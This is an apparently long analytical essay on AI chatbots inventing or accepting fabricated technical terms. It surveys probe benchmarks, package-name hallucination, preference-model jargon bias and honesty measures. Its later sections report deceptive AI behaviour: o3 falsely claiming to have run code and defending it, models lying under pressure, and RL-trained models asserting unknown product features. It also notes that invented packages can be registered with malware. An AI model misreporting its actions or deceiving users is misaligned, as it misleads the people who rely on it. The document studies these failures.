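The researchers would assign participants to versions at random and repeat the test on many topics, so that the result did not depend on one odd word. If people believed the explanation more with "I'll call crumb lag" than with no term, a name would make it more convincing even when readers knew the name was new. If "bakers call crumb lag" raised belief further, the increase would come from the false claim that bakers use the term. This comparison also needs the no-term version, because "I'll call" might lower belief by making the chatbot sound odd. If people believed the explanation as much with the fabricated term as with the real one, they would be trusting an invented word as much as one that bakers use.

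Researchers should ask about belief first. Participants could state, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the loaf sank for the reason given, with a bonus for accuracy. They could then choose one change for the next loaf, either cooling it somewhere warmer, which follows from the false explanation, or letting the dough rise for less time, which would help if it had risen too long. They should be free to look the matter up before choosing, and the researchers could record who does. Asking them to advise another baker would show whether they repeat the term. Researchers should ask for satisfaction ratings last, or from a separate group, because people who have just praised an explanation may feel they ought to believe it.

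Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Some explanations should be true, so that the researchers can tell whether a term makes people worse at judging explanations or only more inclined to accept all of them. The researchers should also tell half of the participants that a chatbot wrote the text and the other half that a person did. If the term had the same effect in both groups, the older psychology findings would apply to chatbots, at least in this respect.

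If each participant judged one explanation, such an experiment would need about 200 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect on satisfaction. It would need about 1,900 per version, or more than 7,500 in all, for the same chance of detecting an effect on belief. These estimates assume that fabricated terms affect satisfaction and belief as much as irrelevant neuroscience affected satisfaction and agreement. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several explanations. An experiment with a few hundred people could easily detect the effect on satisfaction but miss a real effect on belief.

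## How often models invent terms or accept invented ones

Nobody seems to have published how often models invent technical terms. Even if invented terms make false explanations more believable, that would matter much more if models invented one technical term in 20 than if they invented one in 20,000. Researchers have mostly measured whether a model accepts an invented term that a user supplies, which is easier to measure. A model could do well on that test and still invent terms of its own.

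Acceptance of invented terms is easier to measure than invention because the tester knows in advance which term is false. To measure invention, the tester has to check every technical term in an answer, and there may be dozens.

### How a false-term probe works

A false-term probe is a test question containing a term that the tester made up. A good one takes five steps.

1. The tester makes up a term that looks like the field's real ones. Jung and Gonen do this separately for general terms, such as "nuclear chemistry", and for names of particular things, such as "Computational Methods in Systems Biology", because the two follow different patterns.
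2. The tester checks that nobody uses the term, by searching a large collection of text and preferably by asking someone in the field.
3. The tester puts the term in a question that takes it for granted, such as "What is crumb lag?", or in a longer one that mentions it in passing.
4. The tester asks the same questions about real but rare terms, such as "retrogradation", to find out whether the model simply objects to unfamiliar words.
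5. People or other models grade the answers by whether they reject the term, express some doubt but carry on, or explain it as if it were real.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 invented patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, sign or condition. The models elaborated on the made-up detail in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples of the false terms. One model described "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

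A one-line warning in the prompt cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%, so models could often avoid the error but didn't by default. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely token each time, brought no significant improvement, so random word choice was not the main problem. The models tested are now old. The same group published a larger study in February 2026, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, but it tested whether models repeat false medical claims rather than whether they accept false terms.

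For *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontics questions between 26 May and 2 June 2026, without web search. Forty-five of the questions included something made up, such as a bracket system or a measurement index. Claude Opus 4.5 hedged in 42% of its answers to these questions and Llama 3.3 in 9%. Across all five models, 175 of the 225 answers contained no hedging. But software identified hedging by looking for 36 patterns of wording, so an answer that hedged may still have explained the invented thing.

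Hiding the false detail in a realistic question made little difference. For 25% of these questions, models gave answers that could have changed a patient's treatment, compared with 29% of the questions that were openly about something made up. The study recorded no invented treatment protocols in answers to the questions with nothing made up, but it checked for them only in answers to the other 45 questions, so this result can't be used to estimate how often models invent them. Allaf and Ozcan state that their design can't show what models invent unprompted.

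### Nonsense in professional language

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests more broadly whether models accept nonsense. Its second version has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Arena, which publishes the results, every question uses real terminology in a structure that looks legitimate. A model therefore mostly has to recognize that real terms don't fit together. One of the benchmark's 13 techniques is to invent a plausible framework, which is close to a false-term probe, but the overall score combines results from all 13.

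Three models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense. The table shows the share of clear pushback for some of the tested models, each at its best reported setting.

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |

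The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, updated on 7 May 2026, which also lists 39 answers with partial recognition. The others come from Arena's undated page, which covers models released up to early 2026. That page isn't entirely consistent, since it gives the top 11 places to Claude models scoring 74% or more but also lists Qwen at 78%. Its three judges agreed on about 80% of grades, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 91% and 13% is far too large to be explained by the judges' disagreement. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably improve their scores, and it lowered them for several model families.

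*Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, an analysis on a personal website, argues that the benchmark measures a style of refusal rather than detection, because a model that flags the nonsense and then tries to be helpful can get the same grade as one that notices nothing. The benchmark has a middle grade to separate these cases, but a ranking by clear pushback alone ignores it. A bigger problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

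### Models that reject real definitions too

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and used software to make a false version of each, either by deleting a qualifying phrase or by swapping key words for related ones. For example, the standard defines "ontology" as the structure of the "terms" used to describe a domain of "knowledge", and the false version replaced "terms" with "relation" and "knowledge" with "aspects". The researchers then asked six model configurations whether each definition was correct.

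The last column averages the two rates. It is the score each model would get on a test with equal numbers of true and false definitions, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
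| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96% of the false definitions, the highest rate of any model, but it rejected nearly all definitions, so its overall accuracy was little better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on BullshitBench, rejected 78% of the correct definitions. The two tests differ too much to prove that Sonnet scores well on BullshitBench because it tends to object, but the results show why tests that use nonsense questions should also include genuine ones.

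These figures may understate the models' ability. Some deletions barely change a definition. For example, one shortened definition still describes a "conversational" system but doesn't state that the conversation is between a user and the system. The printed prompt also has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If the models were given definitions without the terms, it was reasonable to rate many of them incomplete. The study also tested false definitions of real terms, not invented terms, so it is more useful as a warning about test design than as a measure of how often models accept fabricated terms.

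### A fake disease that chatbots brought up themselves

The "bixonimania" case falls between acceptance and invention. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up this eyelid condition and, with her team, published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. One preprint stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

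Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease. In response to others, which only mentioned discoloured eyelids, the chatbots brought up the human-invented term themselves. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that ChatGPT-style systems suggested bixonimania only after going through conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. She sees this as a lesson about training data. However, the answers appeared within months of the posts, so the chatbots may have found the pages by searching the web.

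The team's examples don't give a rate, since they don't show how many questions produced no such response. But they show how a made-up term can start to look established. A journal article later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, and the term now has a Wikipedia page. Someone who checks the word by counting search results will find many.

### Software packages, where someone can count

The best figures on invention come from programming. Programmers use packages of ready-made code, which they download by name from a public registry, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that isn't in the registry, it has made up the name. Researchers count these names because attackers can register one and fill the package with malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's advice.

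Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The researchers found 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. A name counted as missing only if two separate look-ups failed to find it in each of two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

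| Model | Invented names per 100 package mentions | Answers with an invented name, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other. It returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. About 3.1% of its answers with code contained an invented name. If a study reports only errors per answer, a model can therefore score better by not answering.

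Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial ones of 2024 and that open models have caught up. The comparison may make the newer models look better than they are. In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov counted names much as Spracklen and colleagues had and got rates of 4.6–6.1%. Those rates fell by about a fifth after corrections, mainly because many of the names counted as invented were correct. (Python programmers sometimes import a package under a different name from the one they install it under.) The 2024 figures may well include the same mistake. If so, the fairer comparison is between 4.6–6.1% for the newer models and 5.2% for the commercial models of 2024, which suggests no improvement among commercial models. The newer group also includes small models such as GPT-5.4-mini, which ran with minimal reasoning.

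*WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from real conversations with chatbots, found that newer models invented fewer packages and that the names they did invent tended to be one-offs. Churilov's results only partly fit the second finding. Of the 2,282 different names the models invented, all five produced the same 104. These were less than 5% of the names but accounted for about 42% of the times that a model used an invented one. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned informal names from the same web pages or may extend naming conventions in the same way. Because different models can invent the same name, agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence that a name is real.

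An invented name can also become real later. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malware. Anyone who checked only in November would have counted those 25 as real, though they didn't exist when the models wrote them.

### Why scientific terms are harder to count

Checking a package registry can settle whether a package exists, because the registry is where programmers get it. Scientific terms have no equivalent registry. They become established when enough people in a field use them, without needing anyone's approval. Some fields keep official lists of names, such as those for species, genes and chemical compounds, but these lists don't cover the words for effects, methods and theories that explanations rely on. The software engineering standard that Ejaz and colleagues used has 5,381 definitions, but even it doesn't contain every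 term that programmers have agreed on. A model may have made up a term that is missing from the standard, or the term may be too new or too informal to be included.

For most terms, the checker has to search textbooks, papers and trade writing, then decide how much use is enough to treat a term as real. A fifth of the package names reported as invented turned out to be counting errors, even though they could be checked against a registry, so the first count of fabricated scientific terms is likely to be rough.

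The package rates are also a poor guide to what such a count would find. A package name has to be exact, and 54 of the 104 names that all five models invented are one character away from a registered package. In an explanation, an error that small would be a spelling mistake. On the other hand, a programmer finds out quickly when a package won't install, but a reader who repeats "crumb lag" gets no sign that the term is invented.

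### When a model explains itself

Models' explanations of their own behaviour are the hardest to check. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why it ignored an instruction, and it blames "context-fold drift", a term invented for this example. The user can search for the term and find that AI researchers don't use it. But if the chatbot had used a real research term, the user couldn't look up whether the mechanism it names had affected that conversation.

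*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That method is real and the terms are correct, so looking them up would not have exposed the error. The tracing method is approximate, and the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the result is direct evidence that a model's fluent account of a calculation can differ from the calculation itself. Rips had the same problem with the model that coined "actorive". It said it had copied the pattern of "causative", which sounds reasonable but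 can't be checked from the conversation.

Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about mechanisms, at least for whoever runs the system. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reports that o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users questioned these claims, o3 often defended them with more invented details. The testers knew the claims were false because they knew which tools the model had. Ordinary users may not know this, and "I ran the script on my laptop" contains no unfamiliar term that might make them suspicious.

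A count of fabricated terms should treat models' explanations of their own behavior separately, because checkers can find out whether AI researchers use a term but will usually have to record whether the explanation is true as unknown.

### Two measures worth publishing

Two numbers would describe how often a model invents terms, if everyone counted the same things. Let T be the number of technical terms in a sample of answers, C the number of those the model coined, and F the number of coined terms it presented as established.

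The number of fabricated terms per 100 technical terms is 100 × F/T. Readers need this rate to decide how far to trust an unfamiliar term. F/C is the share of coined terms that a model presents as established instead of telling the reader they are new. Since F/T = C/T × F/C, a model can fabricate fewer terms either by coining fewer or by marking more of them as new. The example below uses made-up figures.

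| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms (T) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Coined terms (C) | 30 | 120 |
| Coined terms presented as established (F) | 24 | 24 |
| Fabricated terms per 100 technical terms | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of coined terms presented as established | 80% | 20% |

Readers of both models would encounter invented terms presented as real equally often. But Model A rarely invents terms and usually presents them as real, while Model B often invents terms but usually labels them as invented, so their developers would have different problems to fix.

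Checkers should count each term once per answer and leave out any that the user supplied, since those belong to the false-term probe. If an answer uses a coined term without indicating that it is new, checkers should count the term as presented as established, because the reader can't tell the difference. Terms that checkers can't identify as real or fabricated should have their own category, as in Churilov's study, and the results should show how much the rate would change if all of them were fabricated. At least two people should independently decide what counts as a technical term.

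The rate also depends on the questions. The models Churilov tested invented about twice as many package names per 100 mentions when another model had written the questions (4.8–5.4) as when the questions came from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum (2.3–3.1). A sample of what people really ask chatbots would give the most useful figure, but it would need to be fairly large. If 24 of 2,000 terms were fabricated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.8 per 100, and it would be wider if the fabricated terms came in clusters.

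Nobody appears to have published, for any model, the number of fabricated terms per 100 technical terms or the share of coined terms presented as established. The closest figure to the first is Churilov's rate for fabricated packages, which comes to about 4.4 per 100 mentions across the five models. The second doesn't seem to have even a rough equivalent.

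## Why training produces invented and needless technical terms

Nobody seems to have traced an invented technical term back to the stage of training that produced it. The best evidence comes from related errors, such as made-up birthdays, and from the models that score chatbots' answers during training. This evidence explains chatbots' needless jargon better than their invented terms.

### Why guessing pays

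In pretraining, a model can learn the form of a technical term without learning whether anyone uses it. Names of bacteria are an extreme case. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* points out that their Latin format is so rigid that even a newly coined name looks right. Academic titles also have a recognisable form. OpenAI describes asking three chatbots for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, the first author of its paper on hallucination. One answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", the other two gave different titles that sounded just as plausible, and all three were wrong.

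The paper also estimates a minimum rate for such errors. When facts follow no pattern, the share that a model fresh from pretraining gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Something similar may hold for specialist vocabularies, which contain many rare words, but the estimate assumes that the right answers are random, and technical terms are partly predictable from their parts.

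Developers can train the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. OpenAI found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the model's score. The tenth may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with some made-up content.

OpenAI proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the average score for a guess.

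| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Threshold of 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold of 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much these benchmarks affect what models learn. It also applies best to questions that ask for a name, such as "What do bakers call a loaf that sinks in the middle?" A chatbot explaining why a loaf sank can describe the cause in plain words, so it doesn't need to guess a term. But a grader that checks only the final answer won't penalise an invented term in the explanation.

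### How an unfamiliar name can get through

To admit ignorance at the right times, a model needs a way to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. One component was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The first responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the second to "Turquoise Submarine", which the Beatles never recorded.

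These signals can affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed the signal, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" signal made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The changes were also very large, about twice the overall size of the model's activity at that point, so the experiment doesn't show how much the signals matter in ordinary use.

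Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of internal components pushes the model to reply that it lacks information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other components that suppress this response. If the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, these components can still suppress the default response, and the model then makes up a plausible answer.

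A technical term built from familiar words might cause the same misfire. If a baker asks how to prevent "differential crumb lag", the words "crumb" and "lag" could be enough to make the model answer. But familiar words don't always cause a misfire, since "Turquoise Submarine" activated the "unknown" signal. Neither study tested technical terms.

Both studies were also about names in the user's question. Their results could help explain why models accept invented terms from users, but they are much weaker evidence about terms a model invents itself, because they don't show that a model checks its own wording in the same way.

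### How preference models score jargon

A preference model is trained on human choices between answers. Developers use it to score a chatbot's answers during training, so if it scores jargon too highly, the chatbot learns to use more jargon.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested preference models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, flattery or jargon. For jargon, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer in specialist language, then rewrote that version in simple words. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In their example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes a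 sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. After the researchers dropped ties and split votes, 91 pairs remained. People preferred the jargon version 20.9% of the time, while four preference models chose it 47.5% of the time on average.

The preference models failed to penalise jargon as people did, although they didn't favour it outright. More than half of their choices went against the human majority, whereas always choosing the plain version would have done so in only 20.9% of pairs. Three general-purpose models that the researchers used as judges, including GPT-4o, also departed from people's preferences, though most strongly on length and vagueness.

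People's dislike of jargon here fits Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that readers are less satisfied with an informative explanation when technical terms replace plain words. People might prefer jargon when choosing between two circular answers, where it can seem to supply the missing explanation, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test that.

To find the source of the preference models' tolerance of jargon, the researchers examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train them. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight preference doesn't prove that they liked the jargon, since answers with more technical terms may also have been more detailed or accurate. A preference model can't easily separate the effects of these features on people's choices.

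### What a small bonus does

Preference models usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose two explanations of the sunken loaf are equally accurate and would score the same, except that one gets a bonus for jargon. With no bonus, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A bonus of 0.18 raises the jargon version's chance to about 54%, roughly the share in the training data. A bonus of 0.5 raises it to 62%, and a bonus of 1 to 73%.

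A chatbot's training can magnify a small bonus for jargon because it uses the scores themselves. With a bonus of only 0.18, the jargon version always outscores an equally good plain one, and even outscores a plain answer that would otherwise be ahead by 0.1. If training keeps pushing the chatbot towards higher scores, a slight human preference for jargon can become a habit in the chatbot.

The four preference models don't seem to have consistently rewarded jargon, since they chose it slightly less than half the time. Their scores would push a chatbot towards jargon on some questions and away from it on others, while people's choices would have pushed it away much more often. So preference models are a good explanation for why training fails to remove needless jargon, but a weaker one for why chatbots start using it.

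### Retraining the preference models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the preference models. They took pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the answer people had rejected. They trained the models on these pairs to choose the other answer. For jargon, they used 750 such examples and 250 more from Chatbot Arena.

Afterwards, the preference models chose jargon about 22% of the time, close to the figure for people. This was a drop of 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 39.1). The models also disagreed with people less often, by 17 points (2.9 to 31.1). Their average scores on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, barely changed. When the researchers trained the models against length, vagueness and jargon together, they chose jargon just over 23% of the time.

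But after a 17-point drop from more than 50%, the models still disagreed with people in about a third of pairs or more. Always choosing the plain version would have matched people's choices more often. The retrained models chose jargon about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so they hadn't learned much about when readers want it. The researchers didn't use the retrained models to train a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

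The rewriting instructions called for terminology from the relevant field, so the study measured reactions to specialist language in general, not to invented terms. A preference model might score "differential crumb lag" as highly as a real term if it responds to how technical an answer looks, but might not if it has learned which terms bakers use.

### Complaints about Claude's shorthand

In 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models wrote in dense, undefined shorthand. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, partly supports this complaint. It lists dense, hard-to-follow writing among the main themes in feedback from early users, who also reported that the model volunteered less explanation of its work.

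Anthropic found invented jargon too, but mainly in text that users don't normally read. It used older Claude models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. In a few types of task, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long stretches of work. It typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

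One possible cause is that training scores the model on the result of the task, so the model isn't penalized for writing notes that nobody else can follow. Some of that shorthand could then carry over into its replies. This is speculative, and models usually return to normal language when they reply, which is evidence against it.

Users' complaints suggest more than one cause. The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026) blames a more direct style, which Anthropic had announced in its release notes, for making complex work harder to follow. Its remedy was an instruction to spell out the reasoning and define terms in the text. The newsletter The Daily Claude reports almost the opposite problem with the later Opus 5, whose answers contained so much filler and self-correction that experienced developers skipped them.

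Many of the words that annoyed people were already in use. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes a Reddit discussion from July 2026 in which users complained about words such as "footgun", "yak shaving" and "blast radius". Others replied, correctly, that these are ordinary engineering slang. A footgun, for example, is a feature that makes it easy to harm your own work, and programmers used the word long before Claude existed. Such words may still be a poor choice for a reader who doesn't know them.

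One user in the same discussion gave a better example of invention, in which Claude started writing "IV" for "initialVerification", a name in the user's program. The abbreviation was confusing, but it didn't imply that programmers generally use "IV" this way.

| Wording | Is it established in the field? | Problem for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Footgun", without a definition | Yes | The reader may not know the word |
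| "IV" for "initialVerification" | No | The reader has to guess what it stands for |
| "Crumb lag, a well-documented effect" | No | The reader may believe that bakers recognise the effect |

Undefined shorthand becomes a fabricated term when the context suggests that a field uses it, as with "actorive" in a discussion of linguistics. Rewarding a model for defining its terms would clear up shorthand such as "IV", but it wouldn't necessarily stop fabrication, because the model could define "crumb lag" clearly and still falsely claim that the effect is well documented.

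## Whether fabricated terminology is a distinct failure of honesty

If a chatbot invents the term "crumb lag" and calls it a well-documented effect, it makes a false claim about what bakers have documented as well as about bread. Researchers could treat the claim about bakers as one more factual error, count it separately, or call it dishonest. The case for counting it separately is fairly strong. Calling it dishonest would require evidence of what the model had learned about the term and how that affected its answer, and there is little such evidence.

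### Four ways to go wrong about a term

The examples in the table are about a human baker because it is easier to say what a person believes than what a model believes.

| Notion | What it takes | What a baker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | A false belief | Tells a customer that bakers call the dip "crumb lag", and believes it |
| Lying | Stating what one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it | Makes up "crumb lag" and tells the customer it is a standard term |
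| Deception without a false statement | Using true statements to create a false belief | Says "I've heard bakers call it crumb lag", having heard it only from apprentices who learned it from him |
| Bullshit | Indifference to whether a statement is true | Says "crumb lag" because it sounds professional, without wondering whether anyone else uses it |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" this technical sense in a 1986 essay. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that chatbots fit it because they can't care whether what they write is true, so they are bullshitting even when they get things right. On that view, a chatbot that uses the real term "retrogradation" correctly is bullshitting just as much as one that invents "crumb lag". This may be a fair description of chatbots, but it doesn't distinguish fabricated terms from anything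 else they write.

The other notions require some way to find out what a model believes, or at least something that plays the part of a belief.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of honesty measure knowledge instead, because a model that knows more makes fewer false statements whether or not it would lie. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends others to accept, and inaccuracy as a false belief.

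Their test has 1,500 examples, each about one checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if the belief is wrong.

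The ten models in the main results lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. These models are all old now, so the comparison across 27 models matters more here. In that comparison, more training compute correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60), so an accuracy score can't substitute for an honesty score.

In principle, the same method would work for terminology. Researchers could neutrally ask a model several times whether bakers use the term "crumb lag", then compare the replies with how the model presents the term in an explanation. The closest existing prompts may be the "Fabricated Statistics" group, which tests whether a model invents or manipulates numerical data, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

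But MASK counts only explicit falsehoods. It could catch "bakers call this crumb lag" but would probably miss an answer that uses the term as if bakers knew it. A baker's question about a sunken loaf also puts no pressure on the model to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues built the intention to deceive into their scenarios rather than checking for it, so a contradiction in an ordinary conversation would be weaker evidence of a lie.

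### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to turn Frankfurt's idea into a number. Their Bullshit Index compares the probability p that a model gives to each of a set of statements with whether it claims that the statement is true:

Index = 1 − |r|, where r = (mean p of statements claimed true − mean p of statements claimed false) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

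Here σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. If its claims follow its beliefs, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If its claims are unrelated to its beliefs, the index is close to 1.

Suppose a model uses four technical terms. It gives two of them a 90% chance of being in use and the other two a 10% chance.

| Terms it presents as established | r | Index | What the pattern suggests |
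|---|---|---|---|
| The two likely ones | 1 | 0 | Its claims follow its beliefs |
| One likely and one unlikely | 0 | 1 | Indifference |
| The two unlikely ones | −1 | 0 | Systematic lying |
| All four | Undefined | Undefined | There is nothing to compare |

The last row is a problem for terminology because the formula gives no score to a model that presents every term as established, which may be the clearest case of indifference. The index also describes a set of claims, so it can't be used to judge whether any one term is bullshit.

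The index is more useful for comparing a model before and after training. In a simulated shop, a model had data on the features of several products, while the customer could see only the prices. Reinforcement learning for customer satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. When the model had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% after. In one example, the trained model told the customer that a microwave had a quick-start button, though nothing in its data showed whether it did. The model's estimates of what was true had not deteriorated in the same way, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

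A chatbot would make a similar error if it presented a term as established among bakers without knowing whether they use it. But the experiments rewarded two small models for pleasing customers and didn't test vocabulary.

The paper also reports high scores for two commercial models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These are less convincing. The researchers used only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw, so the models' beliefs about the flaws may hardly have varied, and a correlation with something that hardly varies reveals little. (The printed correlations, −0.48 and −0.13, are also ten times too large to give those scores.)

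The paper sorts misleading text into four main categories, and none of them quite fits a fabricated term.

| Category | Would it cover "crumb lag, a well-documented effect"? |
|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent text with no substance | Yes, if the answer explains nothing else |
| Paltering: true statements that mislead | No, because the claim about documentation is false |
| Weasel words: vague wording, or appeals to unnamed experts | Partly, since "well-documented" doesn't mention who documented it |
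| Unverified claims: confident statements without evidence | Yes, but so would any other unsupported claim |

The instructions for spotting weasel words also list "might" and "could" as examples. A chatbot that honestly wrote "this might be what some bakers call crumb lag" could therefore do worse in this category than one that stated the same thing as fact.

### Deception that nobody asked for

MASK and the simulated shop both gave models a reason to mislead. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception when prompts gave no such reason. They define deception as deliberately trying to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Sixteen models solved puzzles about whether one person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances, and the researchers calculated two scores.

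The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a long puzzle wrong but correctly answers a shorter question about the same chain. The intention score compares accuracy on equally hard puzzles whose answers are "yes" and "no". A model that solves 90% of the "yes" puzzles and 60% of the "no" puzzles would score log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, while a model equally accurate on both would score zero. The researchers also reversed the wording of each question to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".

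| | Errors lean one way | Errors don't lean either way |
|---|---|---|
| The model contradicts its answer to the easier question | Deception | Guessing |
| The model's answers are consistent | Hallucination | Truthfulness |

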